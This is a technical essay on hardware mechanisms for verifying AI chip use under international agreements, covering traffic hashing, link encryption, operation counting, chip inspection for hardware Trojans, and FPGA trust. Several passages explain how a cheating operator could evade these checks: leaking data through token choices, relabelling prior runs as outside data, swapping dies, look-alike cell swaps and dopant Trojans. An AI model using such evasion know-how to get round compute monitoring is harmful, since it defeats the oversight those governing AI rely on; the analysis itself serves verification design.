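Cankaya and colleagues suggest ten tokens per packet for a different reason, which is to keep the Prover's output secret. A model's vocabulary has around 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token in a predictable wrapper, the Verifier could hash every possibility in advance and read the output from the hashes. They estimate that one Bitcoin-mining chip could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing a hundred packets together would also solve the problem, without changing what users receive.

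### Encrypting the links between chips

AI chips exchange far more data with each other than with users. Petrie and Aarne propose that the module encrypt data leaving the secure enclosure, both to keep it secret and to control which chips can work together. When a job starts, the operator declares which chips will exchange data. Each module asks a governance system for permission to send to the chips on its list, and receives an approval certificate and those chips' public keys. The module then generates a random session key, encrypts it with the public keys and sends them the result. A chip that is not on the list never gets the session key and cannot read the data, so a rule could confine a training run to a fixed set of chips.

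Approving connections is light work, comparable to a licence check, because it happens once when the cluster forms. Encryption has to process every byte. The proposed cipher, AES-256 in a mode called GCM, applies 14 rounds of about four operations to each byte, or roughly 50 in all. An authentication tag, which exposes any alteration, brings the total to about 75. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 byte-sized operations a second. For NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between neighbouring chips, the share is

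900 × 10^9 bytes/s × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3 per cent

The same calculation gives about 11 per cent for the 3,000 GB/s that flows between the chip and its memory, and 0.5 per cent for the 128 GB/s of PCIe, the slower connection to the rest of the server and the wider network. Petrie and Aarne print the memory bandwidth in their PCIe formula, evidently by mistake, because their 0.5 per cent is correct only for 128 GB/s.

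These percentages look small only because the H100 is so powerful. Dedicated circuits do better than general arithmetic units, but the job still takes many of them. An AES circuit that finishes one 16-byte block per clock cycle handles 3.2 GB/s at 200 MHz, so a single chip's PCIe traffic would take 40 such circuits and its NVLink traffic about 280. By comparison, 250 hash cores could cover the user traffic of 100,000 chips.

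Network cards with built-in encryption already reach 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s), which is one reason Petrie and Aarne see the network card as the most promising place for a third party to add a module. To save logic, the guarantee processor could instead control a separate encryption engine, or authenticate only a random part of the traffic. A separate engine would still be part of the trusted computing base because it would hold the keys. The protocol also gives each sender one key for all its recipients, so an attacker who breaks into one module can read the traffic of every chip that sends to it, or forge messages from those chips.

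### Re-running, counting and evaluating

Encryption and hashing do not show what an AI chip computed, but a module can check this by copying the inputs of a randomly chosen computation, redoing the arithmetic and comparing the results. Petrie and Aarne would ideally recheck 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's work, which is the share done by one of its 192 identical streaming multiprocessors. Even for the older H100, 1/192 of the chip's throughput is about 10 trillion byte-sized operations a second. A 200 MHz chip would have to do about 50,000 operations per clock cycle to match that.

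The module also needs the Prover's most sensitive data, including parts of the model. Petrie and Aarne would have the module read them directly from the AI chip's memory over PCIe, but they warn that a sophisticated Prover might be able to falsify those readings.

Counting operations across a cluster needs much less arithmetic. Regulators use the number of operations behind a model as a rough guide to its capabilities, and the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25. The module's job is to work out how many operations, on any chip, could have contributed to a given result. Petrie and Aarne propose this method:

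1. Each chip restarts with its memory cleared, and its module creates a new session number with a count of zero.
2. The module adds the operations that its own chip performs.
3. Every message to another chip starts with a log of all the sessions that could have influenced the data, and the count for each.
4. The receiving module adds any new sessions to its own log. Where it already has a session, it keeps the higher count.

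The log lists each session separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, chip A would add B's 3,000, which already includes A's work, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries give the correct total of 3,000.

The comparisons are simple, but they need a lot of memory. At 28 bytes per entry, a million sessions take about 30 MB, about 5,000 times as much as the 6502 prototype's program and working memory. Recording every computation would take far more space. At 10 KB a second per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte to the record every second.

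A developer could also defeat the count by bringing in the results of one run as "outside data" for the next. Petrie and Aarne would have the module hash all incoming data and accept it only if an auditor vouches for it or it has been on record for long enough. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month wait, they estimate that reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months. The module still needs a count from each chip, and their options for getting it are the chip's own counters, the programs it runs and its power use, all of which have weaknesses.

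A small module could not run model evaluations itself. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. At two operations per parameter, one arithmetic unit running at 200 MHz would take about six minutes to produce a single token, and the module would need hundreds of gigabytes of memory to hold the model. A module could more realistically record that the AI chips ran an agreed test on an agreed model.

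### Ways to keep the module small

The most effective way to save logic is to record a commitment to everything and check only a sample. The module hashes all the traffic, or the chip's memory at random moments, and the Verifier chooses which records to examine only after the hashes are fixed. By the same formula as for dissecting sample chips, if a fraction *p* of the records is false and the Verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

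1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of catching a Prover who misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. The number of checks does not depend on the total number of records, so a data centre ten times as large needs no more checks to catch the same fraction. But 0.1 per cent of the work of 100,000 GPUs is the work of 100 GPUs, and catching a tenth of that amount with the same confidence takes 32,000 checks. As with the chips, sampling is unlikely to catch a single violation.

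Sampling also lets the hardware be slow. One of the 1.6 Gb/s hash cores could fingerprint an H100's 80 GB of memory in under seven minutes, if someone keeps an unchanging copy for it to read.

Weak modules could also check work by re-running parts of it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an AI chip may run about ten kernels, or small programs, a second. A module a thousand times weaker than the one they want would need about 100 seconds to repeat one multiprocessor's share of a kernel. At that rate, 100 modules could finish 3,200 checks in under an hour if the Prover had stored the inputs.

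A second way to save logic is to separate recording from evaluation. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose only captures evidence. A separate cluster later repeats the computations that the Verifier has challenged and checks whether they were legal. The recorder doesn't depend on what the treaty forbids, so when the rules change, the parties can update that cluster and leave the modules alone. Petrie and Aarne suggest running improved classifiers over old logs, which would make cheating riskier because a disguise that works now might be detected later.

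Separating the jobs requires the Prover to store its data. A year of user traffic in the inefficient one-token format takes up about 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Trust is a bigger problem, because the evaluation cluster handles the Prover's actual data on powerful chips. The most complicated hardware is no longer in the module, but the agreement still depends on it.

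Checking a result can also take less logic than producing it. Researchers at Princeton University developed this idea for ordinary computers. *TrustGuard* (Ghosh, 2017) describes a small separate chip called the Sentry, which sits on the only path between an untrusted processor and the outside world and releases only results it has checked.

The processor runs the program and sends the Sentry the result of each instruction. The Sentry repeats each instruction to check the result. Suppose a program calculates *a*, uses *a* to find *b*, and uses *b* to find *c*. The processor has to do these steps in order. The Sentry can check all three at once because it already has the reported values of *a* and *b*, and if either is false, the check on that value will fail. This lets a slow Sentry keep up with a fast processor. A tree of hashes lets the Sentry detect altered data in ordinary memory without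 storing all of that data itself.

In Ghosh's simulations, the processor lost 8.5 per cent of its performance when the Sentry ran at half the processor's clock speed. In simulations with different settings, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) reported losses of 15.2 per cent at half speed and 18.3 per cent at a quarter, in *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security*. The team also built a Sentry on an FPGA with 3,543 lines of hardware code, compared with 7,270 for a simple processor and 15,000 to 23,000 for high-performance ones.

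TrustGuard does not carry over easily to AI chips. The Sentry leaves out the circuits that make a processor fast, such as those that predict the next instruction, but it still needs arithmetic units, and nearly half of its code is for floating-point arithmetic. AI chips devote far more of their hardware to arithmetic, so a Sentry for one could leave out much less of the chip's hardware. Zhang and colleagues tested a single processor core and thought that giving each core of a larger chip its own Sentry would need an infeasible amount of bandwidth. They also assumed that attackers have no physical access to the Sentry, but a Prover would have that access.

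A module can check a matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of the work in AI, with far less arithmetic than repeating it would take. To test whether *C* = *A* × *B*, the module can pick a random vector *r* and compare *C* × *r* with *A* × (*B* × *r*), a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 2*n*³ operations and the check takes about 6*n*², or about 1,400 times fewer when *n* = 4,096. A wrong answer can pass the test with one random vector, so the module repeats the test with others. Because AI chips round their results, the test needs a tolerance, in which a Prover might hide small changes. The module also has to read all three matrices, so the method does not save bandwidth.

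### Where small modules fall short

The hardware that connects a module to a fast link may be more complicated than the rest of the module. Cankaya notes that a tap on an optical fibre needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits, and that securing the supply chain for such a chip takes years even when only one country has to trust it. The hashes from a 200 MHz hashing chip would be only as reliable as that processor, because a Trojan in it could feed the chip different bits from those that leave the building. Spreading the traffic over many slower links would simplify the signal processing but leave more devices to inspect. Alternatively, each side could monitor the other's electronics through optical splitters.

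A module can also record only what passes through it. PCIe carries 128 GB/s per chip towards the wider network, about 14 per cent of what NVLink carries and 4 per cent of the memory traffic. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, NVLink joins 72 chips, so a job that fits inside one group could run with hardly any traffic through a module on the network card. A tap at the edge of the data centre misses even more. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their tap does not directly prevent secret workloads and only makes it harder to get the results out.

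A Prover could still leak data through permitted traffic by hiding it in its choice of words, because AI chips do not always produce exactly the same output twice. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the Prover could leak about 0.1 bits per token this way even if the Verifier repeated the computations. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The hashes would all match, because the Prover did send those tokens. Making the computations exactly repeatable would prevent this, but it requires changes to the AI software.

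The flexHEG proposal also deliberately gives up some simplicity for flexibility. Petrie and Aarne make general-purpose logic their first requirement because they expect both AI and the rules to keep changing. A fixed hash circuit cannot be updated to recognise reinforcement learning, a training method based on trial and reward, but a processor with new software might be able to. Their ideal guarantee processor also includes a random number generator, protection against electrical interference and the ability to read the AI chip's memory. Each feature has a good reason, but together they recreate the creeping complexity that Glaser blamed for problems in warhead verification.

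Mistakes in fixed logic are hard to correct. Petrie and Aarne consider giving the module a minimal set of rules that nobody could ever revoke, so that the other parties could not use an update to shut down a country's chips completely. If someone then found a security flaw in those rules, the parties could not repair it without the chip owners' cooperation. If the whole module were built from fixed circuits, the parties would never have to inspect an update, but they would have to replace every device to correct a mistake.

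## Does an older manufacturing process make a chip easier to inspect?

Designers can use an old manufacturing process for a governance module that handles licence checks, power metering and hashing. The larger features make the chip easier to inspect, but most of the reduction in inspection work comes from having few gates. A careful attacker can also make some changes that a microscope would miss, whether the process is old or new.

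### From sealed module to netlist

The parties have to pick the chips to be destroyed for inspection at random, and only after manufacture, because a cheating factory that could predict the selection would leave those chips clean. It is best to sample finished modules awaiting installation, since bare dies would not show any changes made during packaging. Before destroying a module, the laboratory records its electrical behaviour, such as its power draw and timing, so that it can compare the modules that go into service with one whose insides it has seen.

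Next, technicians open the package, usually with acid or by grinding, to expose the die, which they can image from either side. From the front, they remove the layers of wiring one at a time and image each one. From the back, they thin the silicon underneath the circuit until the transistor layer shows, along with the ends of the vias, the small metal plugs that join one layer to the next. The back-side route needs only one set of images. These show which gates the chip has but not the wiring higher up, so a rerouted wire several layers above would not appear.

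A scanning electron microscope images only a small patch of the die at a time, so software has to stitch thousands of images into one picture and line it up with the published layout. Most digital chips consist of standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform one small logic function. Designers pick them from a library that typically has a few hundred types. The layout specifies which type of cell belongs at each position, so software can cut out the image there and compare it with other copies of the same type. An inspector can do this without understanding the circuit.

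Matching the layout to the netlist is harder. After a full front-side delayering, software traces the outlines of wires and vias in each image, stacks the layers, and works out which gates connect to each other. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned layout with the hardware code as an open research problem. Much of the relevant skill comes from reverse engineering, where analysts recover a chip's logic from its physical form. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces how that field moved from manual study of circuits to graph theory and machine learning. Inspectors of a shared module have an easier task than reverse engineers because they already have the netlist and only need to confirm that the layout matches it.

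### How the imaging load grows

Suppose the die measures 10 square millimetres and each pixel covers a square 20 nanometres wide. One layer then takes

10 mm² ÷ (20 nm)² = 10^13 nm² ÷ 400 nm² = 2.5 × 10^10 pixels

A very fine process might require 2-nanometre pixels. The same die would then take 2.5 × 10^12 pixels per layer, 100 times as many. At one byte per pixel, the data grow from 25 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes. If the microscope records ten million pixels a second, the imaging time grows from 42 minutes to about three days.

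This makes old processes look far better than they are, because 10 square millimetres of a finer process also holds far more gates. The fair comparison is between two chips with the same logic. Call the feature size *F*. A gate takes up some number *k* of squares of side *F*, and the inspector needs *m* pixels along each feature, so each pixel is *F*/*m* wide:

pixels per gate = *k* × *F*² ÷ (*F*/*m*)² = *k* × *m*²

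The number of pixels needed to image a gate is roughly the same whatever the feature size. Using round values, suppose a gate's area is 400 times the square of the feature size (*k* = 400) and the image has 5 pixels across each feature (*m* = 5). Each gate then takes 10,000 pixels per layer on any process. A million gates would cover about 3.2 square millimetres at 90 nanometres and 0.31 at 28 nanometres, but both versions would need 10 billion pixels per layer. Real processes do not shrink every part of a gate equally, so the pixel count is only roughly constant.

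The number of gates, on the other hand, changes the load enormously. These estimates use the same round values, four transistors per gate and ten million pixels a second:

| Chip | Transistors | Pixels per layer | Imaging time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6502 processor | 4,237 | 1.1 × 10^7 | 1 second |
| One of Petrie's licence-checking blocks | Up to 40,000 | 10^8 | 10 seconds |
| Hashing chip with 250 SHA-256 cores | 10 million | 2.5 × 10^10 | 42 minutes |
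| Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | 2 × 10^14 | About 230 days |

The figure for the hashing chip assumes that the mixing circuits need as many transistors as storage does, which is 5 million. At ten layers per chip, one microscope could image the hashing chip in about seven hours and the H100 in a little over six years. An older process would not by itself make the H100 faster to image, since a 90-nanometre version would need just as many pixels. It would also be too large to make as one die.

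Larger features still have benefits that the pixel count leaves out. A speck of dirt that hides one gate at 90 nanometres hides about ten at 28, because (90 ÷ 28)² is roughly 10. A 30-nanometre error in stitching two images together is a third of a feature at 90 nanometres and more than a whole feature at 28. Older processes also tend to have fewer wiring layers, and halving the number of layers halves the number of front-side images and of chances to damage the sample while polishing.

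### Forty changes in four chips

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, tested inspection on real chips. One of its researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed chips for his doctorate and had them made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, so the team had both the design files and the finished chips. According to *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, from HGI, the IT security institute at Ruhr University Bochum, nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, so Moos edited the design files after the chips were made. Each chip then differed from its supposed design, and his colleagues looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

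In the dataset that Puschner, Moos and colleagues describe in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, each chip had ten changes, each replacing one cell with another of the same size. Six changes involved logic cells, and four involved filler cells, which occupy gaps between working cells. The team imaged the chips from the back and checked only the standard-cell area. At 65 nanometres, that area held about 571,000 cells, and the team combined 4,225 microscope images into a picture of the chip.

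The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were logic cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Across more than 1.5 million cells, the software also flagged about 500 that nobody had changed, which an analyst would have to examine one by one. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, later ran a different method on the same images. Their comparison covers the 24 changes to logic cells:

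| Process | Found in 2023 (of 6) | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 (of 6) | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The newest process did worst in 2023, but the results do not improve steadily with age. The oldest chip produced more than twenty times as many false alarms as the 65-nanometre one. The numbers of changes are also small, so a method that missed 15 per cent of logic changes would still find all 18 on the three older chips about one time in twenty.

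The 2023 method compared each cell with a reference image, which was the first copy of that cell type the software found. If the match score was doubtful, the software compared the positions of the vias. Dorschel and colleagues built a cleaner reference by lining up 50 copies of each cell type, keeping only the vias that appeared in most of them, and checking the result by hand. A cell counts as suspicious if it fits another type in the library clearly better than the type named in the layout. A stray bright spot usually makes a cell fit every type a little worse, so it raises fewer false alarms than it would under a fixed threshold.

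At 65 nanometres the new method failed differently. The software mistook many bright artefacts in the images for vias, which caused the 5,000 alarms. The older method of comparing whole images worked better there, and Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two together.

The analysis needs little computing power and, apart from a few hours of manual review, ran on a laptop. Finding the vias took one hour at 90 nanometres and 20 hours at 28, where the images were noisy enough to need a slower technique. Two rival states could therefore each run their own software on the same images without trusting the other's. Preparing the sample takes more care. The Bochum researchers warned that one hair or speck of dust could cover a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip, and suggested using a clean room and microscopes built for imaging chips.

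### Cells that look the same

In the 2023 experiment, most of the swapped cells looked different from the originals on close inspection. An attacker who had studied the library would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared every pair of same-width cells with different functions in each library, and scored each pair from 0 (no vias in common) to 1 (identical via patterns).

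The average similarity score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs with a score of 1. The 90-nanometre and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none, though its closest pairs scored 0.97. Many of the closest pairs are logical opposites, such as a gate that passes a signal unchanged and one that flips it. Swapping one for the other lets an attacker reverse a decision inside the chip without moving any wires.

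To estimate how often an inspector would miss such swaps, Dorschel and colleagues treated every copy of each cell in the ten closest pairs as a stand-in for the other cell in its pair. At 90 nanometres, their method missed nearly all swaps within the closest pair and almost none in the other nine. At 28 nanometres, it did very badly on the first five pairs. At 65 nanometres, it missed about a fifth or fewer of the swaps for eight pairs and about half for the other two, partly because of the poor images.

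Better microscopes would not solve this, because even a perfect image of the vias cannot distinguish two cells whose vias are identical. Dorschel and colleagues doubt that a skilled person would do better than the software, and they think that stripping the chip from the front would help with only some pairs of cells. To show that the problem matters, they designed, but did not manufacture, a version of Ibex, a small open-source processor, in which two or three swapped cells cause every program to run with full privileges. Anyone who tested the privilege checks would easily notice the change. A hidden trigger would make it harder to notice but would need many more swaps, which would give an inspector more chances to find one.

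The authors expect look-alike cells to become more common on newer processes, because tighter packing forces cells into a more regular pattern. They examined one library for each of four processes, and the trend among the three older ones is weak. The 65-nanometre library has more close pairs than the 40-nanometre one, despite its larger features. A team they cite found no indistinguishable pairs in a 55-nanometre library.

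For the designers of a governance module, the choice of library may therefore matter as much as the choice of process, and they can fix most of the problem in advance. Dorschel and colleagues redid their 28-nanometre design without the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. The chip grew by 0.013 per cent, and timing and power changed by less than 0.05 per cent. An attacker at the factory could still use the banned cells, but no cell in the approved design would look like them, so a swap would be visible. Designers could go further by creating a library in which every pair of cells differs visibly by some minimum amount.

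### Changes that the picture leaves out

A factory could change what a circuit does without changing the shapes of its cells and wires by altering the doping of a few transistors. Doping adds traces of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Researchers described doping-level Trojans in 2013. In response, *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits* (Sugawara and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can make differences in doping visible as contrast.

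That check works in principle on the look-alike cells too, because cells with the same vias can still differ in their doping. But Dorschel and colleagues expect that producing such images at even quality across a whole die would be costly and difficult, and they left it out of their study. It would be much easier for a small chip. Using the round values above, a licence checker with 40,000 transistors would occupy about 0.03 square millimetres at 90 nanometres, or about 0.3% of the 10-square-millimetre die. A laboratory could image all of it slowly, several times.

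Older processes probably make doped regions easier to inspect too. The London Centre for Nanotechnology's *The tiniest secrets of integrated circuits revealed* reports that the doped structures in current chips are only a few atoms across. It describes a microscope that uses a very sharp probe to send electromagnetic waves into the silicon and locate doped regions below the surface without destroying the chip. The microscope is intended for manufacturers checking their own work. Scanning a probe across a surface is slow, so the method seems better suited to spot checks than to a full die, and it would still need access to the bare silicon.

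Someone might also add a few analogue parts that store charge or react to a voltage. These do not behave like logic gates and need very little space. An inspector with images of every layer has a fair chance of noticing them, because the layout contains nothing at that spot, but one with only back-side images may miss parts that sit among the upper wires. The Bochum experiment did not test for such additions, since all 40 changes were swaps between cells from the same library. It also ignored everything outside the standard-cell area, such as memory and the circuits that drive the chip's pins. A module would need both, so inspectors would have to image them as well.

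Measuring a chip's power draw and timing can reveal some of these additions without damaging the chip, so a laboratory can test every unit. The signal has to stand out from the natural variation between chips. Ten extra gates would add about 1 per cent to the gate count of a thousand-gate chip, and about one part in two billion to that of an H100. Dorschel and colleagues want these tests to be a cheap, routine complement to imaging rather than replace it, because a circuit that waits for a rare trigger can pass any realistic set of them.

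Swapping dies is a simpler way to evade the microscope. The factory delivers perfect chips, the laboratory approves a sample, and somebody then puts a different die into some of the packages. Drawing the sample from finished modules catches this if the swaps are common. Serial numbers offer another partial check. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Cankaya describes an identifier that factories write into one-time fuses while the die is still on the wafer. It typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it, and anyone with access to the chip's test pins can read it. If both states held the factory's list from the start, a module with an unknown or duplicate number would stand out. But the number is read from the die itself, so a substitute could carry a copied one, and the factory could falsify the list.

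All of these checks compare a chip with its design, so they miss any change made to the design itself. *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) searches the netlist for such changes without a clean version for comparison. Its software rewrites the circuit as two-input AND gates and marks each connection that flips the signal. It then learns which connection patterns are normal for that circuit and ranks the gates by how unusual their surroundings are. A trigger that almost never fires tends to connect to the rest of the chip in odd ways, so its gates should rank near the top.

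The researchers ran the software on netlists with up to 9.87 million nodes, which is probably large enough for the hashing chip. It produces a ranked list of gates for engineers to check, but a low-ranked gate could still be part of a Trojan. The researchers accept that a Trojan whose structure imitated ordinary logic could in theory go undetected, though they consider this impractical in a dense chip, and they exclude analogue changes. For a governance module, this kind of search supplements human review of the design. It suits a repetitive chip, such as the hashing chip with its 250 identical cores.

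*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reviews the available countermeasures from design through manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Cankaya and colleagues apply this conclusion to a highly capable attacker and list three threats: malicious design blocks from outside suppliers, doping changes and swapped dies. A software update cannot repair any of them once the chips are in use.

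Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for chips where an attack would do the most damage. They also suggest neutral verification bodies and ways for companies to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets. A governance module would surely belong in the strictest tier. Layers work best when they fail for different reasons. If an attacker has left the vias alone, adding a doping check helps much more than adding a second method of reading vias. Even both kinds of check together would not prove that a chip is free of tampering.

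### Looking inside without destroying the chip

If a laboratory could scan every module without damaging it, inspectors would not have to rely on samples. X-rays pass through a package and silicon, and a computer can combine images from many angles into a three-dimensional model of the wiring. According to Dorschel and colleagues, the sharpest X-ray methods currently need a synchrotron, a building-sized particle accelerator that produces very intense beams. Other non-destructive methods, such as infrared imaging through the back of the chip, do not resolve enough detail.

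The scan also produces more data, because it has to record a volume. If the wiring on the 10-square-millimetre die is 5 micrometres thick, a scan with 20-nanometre resolution has 250 slices and about 6 × 10^12 points. That is 25 times the data from photographing ten layers, for each module.

Larger features may help X-ray inspection more than electron microscopy. Electron microscopes can already resolve a 28-nanometre chip, so a coarser process only makes that inspection easier. With X-rays, coarser features could allow a laboratory instrument to replace a synchrotron. The 6502, which the Princeton group planned to check with X-rays, is the extreme case. Even a blurred scan could reveal a swapped die if the substitute had a different arrangement of large blocks. It would be much less useful for detecting doping changes, which add only traces of foreign atoms and barely affect how the silicon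 absorbs X-rays.

### How many chips to destroy

Until such scans are practical, the parties have to decide how many modules to sacrifice. If 1 per cent of a large stock is bad and the laboratory dissects 299 chips at random, the sampling formula gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad chip. The chance falls quickly when fewer are bad. For a stock of 100,000 modules:

| Altered modules | Chance of finding one by destroying 299 | Modules to destroy for a 95 per cent chance |
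|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95 per cent | 299 |
| 100 | 26 per cent | About 2,950 |
| 10 | 3 per cent | About 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.3 per cent | 95,000 |

Imaging 299 samples of a module as simple as the hashing chip would take one microscope about nine days from the back, or roughly three months for ten layers from the front, plus the time to prepare each chip. A Verifier worried about large-scale cheating could reasonably accept this, since one discovery would expose the scheme.

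The same procedure helps the Prover much less, because the sample will almost certainly miss a single bugged module. But the Prover holds the whole stock before installation, so it can run electrical tests on every module and check every identifier. For anything these checks miss, it can rely on the limits it places on outgoing data.

Suppose the laboratory recognises only half of the altered chips it examines, the same share of logic changes that the 2023 method found at 28 nanometres. Its chance of catching a 1 per cent alteration rate with 299 chips then falls from 95 per cent to 78 per cent. It would need 598 chips to get back to 95 per cent, and no number would be enough if its method could not detect the change at all.

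An attacker who knows the weaknesses of an inspection method will choose an attack that exploits them. A factory prints every chip in a production run from the same masks, the stencils that carry the layout, so a change to the design files on their way to the factory ends up in the whole run. If the change is visible, dissecting a single chip should reveal it, so the attacker has to use a change that the microscope cannot see. An attacker who instead swaps dies during packaging may use a substitute that looks completely different from the approved die, and avoids detection by swapping only a few. Inspectors can guard against the first attack by excluding look-alike cells or checking the doping, and against the second by dissecting more chips, which destroys them.

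Rival states would also need a way to settle an accusation when the inspection has destroyed the chip. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum post about secure processors for ordinary computing, discusses how anyone could verify an inspector's claim in that case, and whether the inspector could stop halfway and keep the remaining parts as evidence. It does not arrive at a protocol. It also points out that a buyer who tests a few chips privately convinces only itself, because the manufacturer and the operator might be working together.

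A change that came from the masks will appear in other chips from the same run, so the accuser can ask the other side to dissect another one. If a single die was swapped, there is no second copy to check, so both states would have to watch the dissection and each keep the full set of images as the microscope produces them. Otherwise the accused state could say that the inspectors had brought the bad chip with them.

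## Is a reprogrammable chip easier to trust than a fixed one?

A factory that makes a custom chip for a treaty knows exactly what it would have to sabotage. It knows less about an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip, because the buyer sets its function by loading a file after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne list FPGAs among the ways to raise trust in a guarantee processor, and the Princeton researchers had wanted to move every function of their Red Pitaya prototype onto one. Both states can then do much of the inspection by comparing the file on every module, without destroying anything. They still have to trust the blank chip, whose design is usually a company secret.

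### How an FPGA works

Most of an FPGA is a grid of identical logic blocks, each containing a few lookup tables. A table with four inputs stores one output bit for each of the 2^4 = 16 combinations of inputs. Storing a 1 in the last position and a 0 in the other fifteen makes the table an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when all four inputs are 1. The positions can be filled in 2^16 = 65,536 ways, one for each possible logic function of four inputs. Wires with programmable switches connect the blocks, and other stored bits determine which switches close. Vendors add some fixed circuits, such as memory, multipliers, clock managers and the drivers for the chip's pins.

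The configuration file, or bitstream, contains all these bits. The most common FPGAs store them in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so the chip reads the file again from outside each time it starts. The file can be far longer than the 6502 prototype's 4,000-byte program. The NG-Ultra, a European FPGA for spacecraft, has 536,928 four-input tables, according to Halfacree's *YosysHQ Celebrates a Major Milestone for Open Source FPGA Tooling*. The tables' contents alone take up about 8.6 million bits, or just over a megabyte, and the switch settings normally take up more.

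Three programs produce the file. A synthesis program translates the hardware code into a netlist of tables, a place-and-route program chooses each table's location and the wires, and a last program writes out the bits. Inspectors have to check these programs as well as the file and the blank chip, because a rigged program would need to add only a small circuit. A circuit that recognises one 128-bit pattern needs 32 four-input tables to compare four bits each, and 11 more to combine the results. Those 43 tables would occupy 0.008 per cent of an NG-Ultra.

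### What becomes easier to check

Petrie and Aarne give three reasons for using FPGAs: people can audit the configuration publicly, the chip's uniform structure might make physical irregularities easier to find, and engineers can make many hardware Trojans impractical by arranging the same logic differently across configurations.

A configuration file is much easier to inspect than a die. Both states can hash the copy stored in every module and compare it with the agreed one, whereas microscope inspection covers only the chips a laboratory destroys. If they know what each bit means, they can also reconstruct the netlist from the file and prove mathematically that the netlist matches the hardware code. Lookup tables the design does not use should be blank, and inspectors can demand an explanation for any that are not.

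An FPGA's uniform structure makes the die easier to inspect. An inspector can compare each logic block with its neighbours and notice one that differs, even without the vendor's layout. But if the factory changed the master pattern for the block, every copy would contain the same change and the comparison would miss it. Uniformity also helps attackers. Mal-Sarkar, Karam and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Validation for FPGA Trust under Hardware Trojan Attacks*, point out that special blocks such as the clock manager stand out from the grid, so an attacker can find them more easily than on an ASIC.

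For their third reason, Petrie and Aarne cite *Hardware Trojan Attacks in FPGA Devices*, in which Mal-Sarkar, Krishna and colleagues (2014) changed how a design maps onto the chip so that it could tolerate Trojans. Suppose a Trojan can corrupt one particular table, and the attacker wants to corrupt the table that decides whether an update has enough signatures. If the parties choose the arrangement at random after the factory has delivered the chips, the attacker has to guess where that table will be. With 1,000 such Trojans among the 536,928 tables on an NG-Ultra, the chance that one is in the right place is about 0.2 per cent.

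That is good protection against cheating on a large scale. It is weaker against an attacker who needs only one compromised module. If 1,000 modules each had their own random arrangement, the chance that at least one would line up with a Trojan is

1 − (1 − 0.00186)^1,000 ≈ 85 per cent

Giving every module the same arrangement would keep the attacker's chance of success at 0.2 per cent, but an attacker who succeeded would control every module. Real software also does not place tables uniformly at random, so an attacker could improve the odds by targeting the areas of the chip that the software uses most.

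Different layouts of the same logic are easy to produce. Place-and-route programs start from a random number, called a seed, and a new seed gives a new layout. Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, ran each test design with five seeds because the speed of the result varied. But each layout is a new file to audit, so the parties would need to automate the comparison with the netlist.

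### Does it help that the factory doesn't know the job?

The FPGA engineer Steve Trimberger has argued that tampering at the factory is unlikely because the factory does not know which design a customer will load. Customers can also test the security features exhaustively and dissect a sample of chips. They can guard critical functions by building three copies of each on the same chip and taking a majority vote of the outputs.

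Mal-Sarkar and colleagues reply that an attacker can target the parts that every design uses. Their examples include a Trojan in the clock manager that counts clock ticks up to a set number. A 50-bit counter at 200 MHz would take 65 days to reach its limit, much longer than most acceptance tests last, and it would work whatever file the customer had loaded. An attacker who wanted to interfere with a particular design could scatter many small Trojans across the chip and hope that some landed in useful places.

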